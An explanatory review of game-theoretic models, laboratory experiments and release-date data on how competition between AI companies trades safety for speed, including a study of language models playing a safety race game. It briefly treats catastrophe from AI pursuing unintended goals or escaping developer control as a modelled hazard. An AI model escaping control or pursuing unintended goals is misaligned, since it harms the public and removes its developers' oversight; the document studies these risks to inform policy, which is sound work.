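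Competition can also make firms release products too late. Suppose an unsafe product costs 7 instead of 5, testing catches only 70% of unsafe products, and a firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market. If both firms release early, each gets 0.10. If both wait, each gets about 0.04, because some unsafe products get through the tests. But if one firm waits while its rival releases, the waiting firm gets 0.32, because it learns from the rival's experience, and the rival loses 0.12. Each firm therefore waits for the other to go first. Choi and colleagues found that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms first release too early and then too late, and that at still higher risk they would not release early even if they cooperated.

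Making firms pay for the harm they cause solves only part of this problem. Choi and colleagues calculated how much liability would make a monopolist release its product at the best time for society. If a safe product earns the firm 1 and gives consumers a benefit of 3, and an unsafe one does harm of 20, the firm should pay 20/(1 + 3) = 5. Two competing firms facing the same liability may still release too early, because each also gains by taking customers from the other. Where policymakers cannot reduce that gain, Choi and colleagues suggest regulating the release directly.

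This reasoning assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that the harm then stops. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model that criminals have already copied or one that escapes its developer's control. In those cases, releasing a product to learn whether it is safe is a much worse idea, and society may benefit when firms wait for each other.

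### Three companies and a shared catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three. Going slower gives safety research more time, so each level of capability is less dangerous when a company reaches it, but the company also spends more months at each level.

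The companies have three reasons to hurry. They prefer profits now to profits later. They compete for a commercial prize, which an earlier company is more likely to win. And each ignores what a catastrophe would cost the other two, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A common rule would set one research share for all the companies to maximise their total payoff. The prize would then no longer encourage speed, because some company wins it whatever the pace. Gan compared the race with the common rule, and also removed the contest and the externality one at a time:

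| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total drop to the 6% reached under the common rule. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the total drop. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the damage will accept three times as much danger for the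 same gain in speed.

The top row of the table is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore gives no evidence that real companies will get through this period in 18 months. It calculates how they would behave under other rules if those inputs were right.

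Some of these results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains on average 44% of the gap, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies choose the assumed 50%. The 69-month figure also assumes that the companies can wait as long as they like. If they can delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

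Delay helps in the model only because safety research makes progress over time, which is the assumption that most needs evidence. Gan inferred the rate of progress from another figure in the AI Futures Project's example, a judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Without this progress, a slower takeoff would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

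#### Open source and audits

Gan found that the companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each company's research would also advance all of them equally, so each would have as much reason to hold back as the industry as a whole. In practice, open-source releases come late and leave much research private, and foreign rivals can read them. Gan counts only the danger that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the model leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm.

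Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. Gan concluded that it will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work, but companies would also spend more on capability, which would offset part of the benefit. In the model, if every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the share spent on capability would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The same safety effort combined with a common rule on speed would lower the chance to about 4%.

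The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that an audit only adds safety work. An audit would make speed less profitable if its findings delayed a launch or exposed the company to lawsuits. The Accord may not have such effects, because it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results, but Gan's calculation does not rule them out.

### Where the models disagree

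In most of the models, more firms mean more danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. In the model of Han and colleagues, the risk needed to keep developers acting safely without regulation rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety to keep up. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the risk of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Gan also found that if each additional company adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, each may go slower, but the total danger still rises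 in the cases Gan calculated.

The models disagree more sharply about **information**. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two level teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions. In Gan's open-source case, companies that are also exactly level go as slowly as they would under a common rule. The results differ because a team in the first model can still win by cutting safety, while a company that must publish every advance cannot get ahead and so has nothing to gain from cutting it. Telling rivals how far a company has got could therefore make a race worse, while giving them the technology itself could calm it. News about safety has other effects. In the fear-of-missing-out case, learning that a rival is still testing makes a firm more careful, and when one firm's release reveals whether both products are safe, the other may wait too long.

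**Extra resources** could make AGI safer or more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the increase on safety. Once there are so many firms that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, more resources make it more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the effect depends on who gets the resources. If the second team in the earlier example gained 0.1 in capability, the lead would halve and the leader's safety would drop from 0.4 to 0.2. If the leader gained 0.1 instead, its safety would rise to 0.6. A government that limits access to chips could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms there are and whether the limit restricts the leader or those behind it more.

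## Models of when rivals can slow down together

In most models of firms that trade safety for speed, each firm chooses once and cannot react to its rivals. AI companies, however, watch one another for years and can change their plans. When one slows down, a rival may slow down too or use the time to get ahead. A firm's decision to slow down therefore depends on which response it expects and how soon it would learn what the rival had done.

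### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, by which they mean that each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else. The factors correspond to the parts of a payoff table. For firm A, let *a* be the payoff if both firms are careful, *b* if only A is careful, *c* if only B is careful, and *d* if both cut safety. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A does better by being careful when

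*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

One factor, High Trust, is a larger *p*. The other four change the payoffs, and with them the amount of trust that A needs. In the assurance game described earlier, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, so A is careful if *p* is above 50%. Changing one payoff at a time lowers this threshold:

| Factor | Example of a change | Trust that A needs |
|---|---|---|
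| Shared Upside | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low Exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low Advantage | *c* falls from 2 to 1.5 | 40% |
| Shared Downside | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*, while fines and liability lower *c* and *d*. A close race raises *c*, which makes cooperation harder.

Askell and colleagues note that when firms meet repeatedly, A needs to know how likely B is to be careful if A is, and how likely B is to cut safety if A does. If B were certain to copy A, A would get 3 by being careful and only 1 by cutting safety, even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table doesn't explain why B would copy A, but two papers by the economists Fudenberg and Koh derive the answer from the firms' profits and from what each firm can see of the other.

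### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at a fixed speed until they choose to stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible, because a firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure to start again. A firm that has stopped still earns profits from its existing technology, but those profits shrink if its rival continues. The risk of a disaster at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology. This risk comes only from development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

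A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which development raises its profits with the hazard rate. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of losing them, continuing is worthwhile. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the hazard eventually exceeds the gain.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the more advanced technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed that its rival, now level with it, would make no more progress. That belief is too optimistic while the rival is still racing, so it gives the firm the strongest possible reason to continue.

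Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because if one firm visibly stops there, the other is certain to stop too. Suppose A stops at the limit. B then has a rival that will make no more progress, and by the definition of the limit B no longer gains by continuing, so it stops too. A can foresee this, so it chooses between stopping together and racing on, and prefers to stop. Below the limit, B would still gain by continuing alone, so A could not count on B to stop at once.

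The upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the examples in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time if it advances while a level rival stands still. If both advance, neither gains market share and profits grow at only 0.3. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and itself grows at a rate of 0.4. The formulas then give:

| Stopping point | Time spent racing | Chance of disaster by then |
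|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.91 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.47 | 78% |

In one equilibrium of this example, both firms go all the way to the upper limit. Observing each other perfectly makes them stop, but much later than if they had decided together.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where danger remains after development ends, for example because existing models could still cause a catastrophe. A firm then weighs its gain from continuing against only the added risk, since it faces the existing risk either way. A higher but constant level of danger lengthens the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

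### Late news and doubts about the rival

If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses some of its profits to its rival in the meantime, and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

Faster news rules out racing forever, but each firm would still rather stop second, because it gains a small lead by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up and the technology passes the upper limit in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay, since a short delay leaves little to gain by holding out.

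A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, and that neither knows which type the other is. Their results fall into three zones of trust:

- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
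- With high trust, stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the minimum for this zone, the chance is at most 25%. At ten times the minimum, it is at most 1%.

Faster news can make cooperation harder before making it easier. In one case from the paper, the hazard rate is 1 a year, so a race lasts a year on average before disaster, and a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The table gives the value of four strategies as a multiple of the firm's current yearly profit. A firm that waits for proof keeps racing past an agreed stopping date until it learns that its rival has stopped.

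| Average delay of news | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 5 months | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3.3 years, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped takes so long that a firm does better by stopping on the agreed date. With a delay of one year, both firms do better by waiting for proof, so neither stops on the date. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the race never ends. With a delay of five months, stopping first is better than racing because the rival soon follows. Cooperation fails in this example for delays between about seven months and 2.3 years, so halving a delay of 3.3 years would make cooperation fail.

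These dates have no bearing on real AI companies. The firms cooperate at such low trust only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. More generally, better monitoring helps a firm that is willing to stop first but can undermine a plan to stop simultaneously.

### Slowing down without stopping

Companies can also slow down, pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh allow this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which they wrote after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. Each of two firms can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, catastrophe occurs at a hazard rate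 that may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate *β* for each unit of its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour:

- In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed.
- In the pacing profile, level firms on the threshold advance at speed *g*. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader slows down for it if that is the leader's best response.

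The pacing profile does not always lead to a safe pace. If the firms start too far above the threshold, they would lose too much by waiting for safety, so they keep racing.

Suppose two level firms start on the threshold, each earning 1 per year, and discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), so the total value to each is

1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)].

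If both race, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but a constant hazard rate *λ* may end them. The value is then

1 / [*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. Cancelling *r* and rearranging gives

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If the hazard changes during the race, *λ* becomes the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the effective hazard must be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per unit of time.

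When this condition holds, pacing is an equilibrium, but the firms may still race. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains from its rival's restraint, so the net loss depends on *α* − *β*. A firm that slows down alone against a rival that always races loses the full *α*, so it will slow down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.3 in the example. Between 0.1 and 0.3, each firm prefers joint pacing but races if it expects its rival to race, as in an assurance game.

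Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Two level firms that trusted each other to go slowly would get 0.4 each.

Below the lower cutoff, a firm can do better by racing than by joint pacing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace can last. Above that cutoff, firms can support pacing with a threat to race forever if either breaks the pace. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms then give up less growth to keep to the threshold. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 under a constant hazard, the lower cutoff in the example would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.3 to 0.12.

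### Hidden internal models

The threat to race works only if firms notice when a rival speeds up. AI companies develop models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and the rival cannot remove that lead by racing too.

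The table continues the example with a discount rate of 0.3 and a constant hazard above the threshold:

| Hazard rate per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium without delay | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.12 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing | 2.9 years |
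| 0.35 | 5.0 | 2.2 | Pacing | No limit |

Information about internal models matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an evaluator from an outside organisation such as METR work inside the company. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. Teams in that model choose a safety level only once, so they can use the knowledge to cut safety but not to punish a rival that speeds up.

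### Testing the assumptions

#### More than two firms

The argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if all of them see every stop immediately and trust each other to be rational. Trust is harder to achieve in a larger group. A firm that thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to stop, independently of the others, should put the chance that all four will stop at only about 66%.

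The effect of one firm's restraint is also less certain. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reported that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach. In Gan's takeoff model, whether rivals slow down depends on the number of companies and the prize for leading the market. With two companies, a small slowdown by one always makes the other slow down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and with five it must be more than 15 times that amount. Otherwise they speed up. Gan's companies cannot change speed during the race, so the model leaves out the threat of retaliation that sustains pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Gan's results are therefore a better guide to what one company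 can achieve alone than to whether an agreement could last.

#### A danger that everyone understands

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it. If, in the pacing example, A correctly believed the hazard rate was 0.2 but B believed it was 0.05, B would expect to gain by racing, so A could not rely on B to pace. B would be sincerely optimistic, but to A it would look much like the type of firm that never stops. Evidence about the danger could then help the firms cooperate more than evidence about B's conduct.

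No one can measure the safety threshold directly, so companies could disagree about whether one of them had exceeded it. Askell and colleagues point out that the terms of an agreement may not make clear what counts as breaking it. A threat to race forever after any violation would then be dangerous, because a single misunderstanding could end the agreement. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent this.

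#### Firms that care only about profit

Askell and colleagues call the assumption that companies pursue only profit a kind of worst case, because they expect that other motives would generally favour responsible development. Fudenberg and Koh agree that pacing would be easier if firms took losses to society into account. But a founder determined to be first to AGI could be harder to restrain than a firm that pursues only profit.

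The assumption also limits what an agreement among firms can achieve. In the pacing example, at a hazard rate of 0.05, both firms earn more by racing, so neither would want an agreement. Yet the public would face a 39% chance of disaster within ten years.

#### Nobody catching up from outside

Two leading firms may hesitate to slow down if a third can overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a similar problem between two countries. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, this source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has limited room to slow down alone.

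If both countries pause AI development, their stock of computing power keeps growing, so either could advance faster if it cheated. In Gan's invented scenario, after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to detect and answer a secret advance. The two countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Joint safety research during the pause extends the agreement from 19 months to about 25, because it makes continued cooperation more valuable. The same problem would arise between companies that paused development but kept buying chips.

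## Laboratory experiments with race games

Economic models show how firms would behave in a race if they calculated their best choice or copied successful rivals. In an experiment, researchers can give real people the same kind of choice, pay them by results and record what they do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a version of the game that Han and colleagues had earlier simulated with SAFE and UNSAFE developers.

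Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data, and neither held. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, and people who chose riskier gambles beforehand did not take more risks in the race. The finding in the paper's title comes from later, exploratory analyses of the same data, which are better at suggesting explanations than confirming them.

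### The rules and a sample race

The researchers recruited people online and paired them at random. Each participant ran a fictional company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, position and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, giving it an expected length of nine rounds.

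In each round, the two companies earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 units each if both played Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 units and the Safe one 0.6. Each unit was worth 2 pence. The company with the most steps at the end won 100 units, or 50 if the two tied. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

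In this invented race, the maximum risk is 60% and play ends after five rounds:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

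A wins with 108.4 units. It played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its chance of a setback is 3/5 × 60% = 36%, and its expected payoff is 69.4 units. B keeps 6.6 units for certain, although it played Unsafe twice. If A had played Safe in the last round, the companies would have tied, each with an expected payoff of 43.3 units. A's last choice raised its own expected payoff by 26 units and lowered B's by 37.

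Over nine rounds at the same maximum risk, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 each. If one always chooses Safe and the other always chooses Unsafe, the safe player can expect 5 and the unsafe player 49. If these were the only two plans available, the race would be an assurance game. But a player facing a rival who always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step, at a risk of only about 7%, so always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in the full game.

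### How people played

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants did not behave as the model predicted. That group may have chosen Unsafe more often because the risk was lower, but 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling.

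The exploratory analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how much each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. Most clearly, participants tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a participant who was level with their rival and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. People who played Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later (coefficient 0.217, *p* < 0.1).

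The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 57%. But this estimate applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If both had played Unsafe, the coefficients add up to +0.21, so the player in front was, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. The −0.296 estimate also loses statistical significance if the analysis excludes first-round choices. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development goes well beyond this evidence.

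The response to rivals is better supported, though its size is uncertain. In a regression that allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If a participant who likes playing Unsafe provokes the rival into doing the same and then carries on, the participant would seem to be following the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

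### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the two-company game, with each model playing against itself. Their rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds differed widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
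| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more among themselves than most of the AI models did. Pham and colleagues used software to group similar sequences of play, which produced 11 patterns. All 11 occurred among people, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two. Some AI models also responded more strongly to risk than people did. At its main settings, the evolutionary model behind the game predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 matched the predictions at the lowest and highest risks, playing Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%. People played Unsafe close to 60% of the time at every risk level.

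Changing the models' instructions to describe the company's executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A race's payoffs alone therefore do not determine how safely players act, at least for language models.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies increased. These figures do not isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies.

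In these larger races, when the instructions gave the executive no personality, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). With a bold executive, it played Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suggest that a company that often plays Unsafe takes the lead by doing so, which would make leaders look reckless even if being ahead had no effect on them. The same problem complicates the human results on race position.

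It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their fullest test of understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions about the current state of a race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. The seven models may do better, but their choices are not good evidence of deliberate strategy until a similar test shows that they can follow the race.

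### Earlier experiments on races and contests

Older experiments on patent races measured how much players invest and gave them no safety choice. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, tested the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers and found only limited support for it. Contrary to the model's predictions, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and leaders did not come to act like monopolists as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the finish, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more as the race went on.

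*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested a race without luck in which each firm picks up some of its rival's knowledge. Players came closer to the theory, investing most when they were level, less when ahead and least when behind. The paper also describes a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which tougher competition made level firms invest more and laggards less, as their explanation of the inverted U would predict.

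Laggards in these experiments tended to hold back, while the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper suggests that they push harder. The two results are compatible because investment costs a laggard money even if it loses the race, whereas an Unsafe move pays more during the race and costs nothing unless the player wins or ties.

Contest experiments have varied the strength of competition directly. In Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, 192 Norwegian students played tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Each student started a round with 100 units and could bet any of them on a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. Whoever had the most units afterwards won a cash prize. With three rivals, a student who bet less than all of them had a 51% chance of taking the prize, because that happens whenever none of the rivals wins the lottery. Yet most students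 bet:

| Tournament | Average bet | Students who bet in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 65% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 80% |
| Four players, told the winner's total after each round | 50.5 | 93% |

The prize was twice as large with four players as with two, which may explain part of the first increase. The larger prize cannot explain the second increase, because only the information changed. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests of two and eight players and found that risk-taking was especially high when players had many rivals and the result also depended more on small differences in performance.

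In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) studied professional biathlon, which combines skiing with rifle shooting. They found that athletes skied faster just before shooting when more rivals were close, and that faster skiing led to more missed shots. The study did not randomly assign the athletes' positions, but its results agree with the experiments. Together, these studies give better evidence than the AI race game that stronger competition makes individuals take more risk.

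### Measuring the effect of competition itself

Every participant in the AI race game had a rival, and the incentive to beat that rival was the same in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment cannot show whether people would have played more safely without competition.

The game also leaves out much of what makes unsafe AI worrying. A setback hurts only the company that took the risk, and only if it wins or ties. At a maximum risk of 90%, losing can therefore be the better result. If one player always plays Unsafe and the other starts with Safe and then copies, the copier loses the race after nine rounds but keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect only 11.8. A catastrophe that hit everyone would hurt the loser too. The prize was worth £2, and the players had no investors, safety staff or reputations to consider.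 With a company at stake, people might be more careful or more determined to win.

A better test would randomly assign people to race against a rival or work alone. A solo player could earn 1 unit for each Safe round and 2 for each Unsafe one, plus a fixed 50 units at the end, which is what each member of a pair gets when both always make the same choice. At a maximum risk of 60%, always playing Safe would earn a solo player 59 units over nine rounds, while a single Unsafe choice would reduce the expected total to 56. Solo players would then choose Unsafe only because of confusion or a taste for risk, which people with rivals have too. If solo players chose Unsafe 30% of the time and paired players 56%, competition would have added 26 percentage points.

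Further groups could separate the ways competition affects safety. Some participants could race against the recorded score of an earlier player, which keeps the prize for winning but removes a rival who can respond. Giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a half-step head start would test whether being behind makes people act less safely. In another group, a setback could wipe out both players' earnings or a donation to charity, which would show whether people take more care when a setback also harms others. Running the same test with managers at technology companies, for much larger sums, would bring it closer to the decisions made at AI firms.

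## What release dates show about rivalry

Companies seldom explain why they launched a product when they did, but launch dates are public. They can help test the first part of the claim about rivalry, that it speeds up release. A list of launches can show whether firms are releasing models more often and whether rivals' launches fall closer together than expected by chance. Both results depend heavily on which launches the list includes.

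### How often firms release

The usual measure of release cadence is the average number of days between launches, or equivalently the number of releases per month, for one firm or for the whole field. Three lists give very different figures for 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists major releases to study how share prices react to them. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts flagship text and reasoning models. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026) includes many smaller models, and it may contain errors because it was generated automatically.

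| List | Firms | Releases in 2025 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues | 5 | 16 | 23 days |
| Segreto | 7 | 24 | 14 days |
| Keenable | 10 | 84 | 4 days |

The lists also differ on how much the field is still speeding up. In Segreto's list, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. In Keenable's, the pace of releases in the first seven months of 2026 was only about 12% faster than in 2025.

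The average gap between releases across the field can shrink without any firm speeding up, because more firms are releasing models. If seven firms each release a model every eight weeks, the field averages one every eight days, and an eighth firm on the same schedule would cut that to seven. Segreto attributes much of the fall to this effect. Each firm's own average gap is a better measure of whether it has sped up. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods.

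SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out minor updates, also finds that these two firms have sped up, while DeepSeek has kept a steady pace. Google is harder to classify because SwiftAlerts found a burst of releases in the spring of 2026 after a flat 2025, but Segreto's count shows the gap between its releases growing in 2026. Both lists show no frontier model from Meta after April 2025. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and gives it about the same capability score as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

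Even Anthropic's acceleration depends on which models are counted. Opus was the largest model in its Claude 4 series, and Epoch AI's release dates for Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are 75, 111, 73 and 70 days apart. By that measure, Anthropic hardly sped up between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of the acceleration came from other models it released in between.

None of these figures measures safety effort. A firm that launches a model every 29 days may have tested each one for a week, or for three months if it works on several at once. A small update may need less testing than a new model, but if launches double and the number of testers stays the same, each launch gets half as much of their time.

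### How long a model stays on top

Another measure of a race's intensity is how long the best model keeps first place. The venture investor Tunguz puts the average at 41 days. The news site AIgazine reports about 35 days, citing an analysis by LMArena. LMArena ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers.

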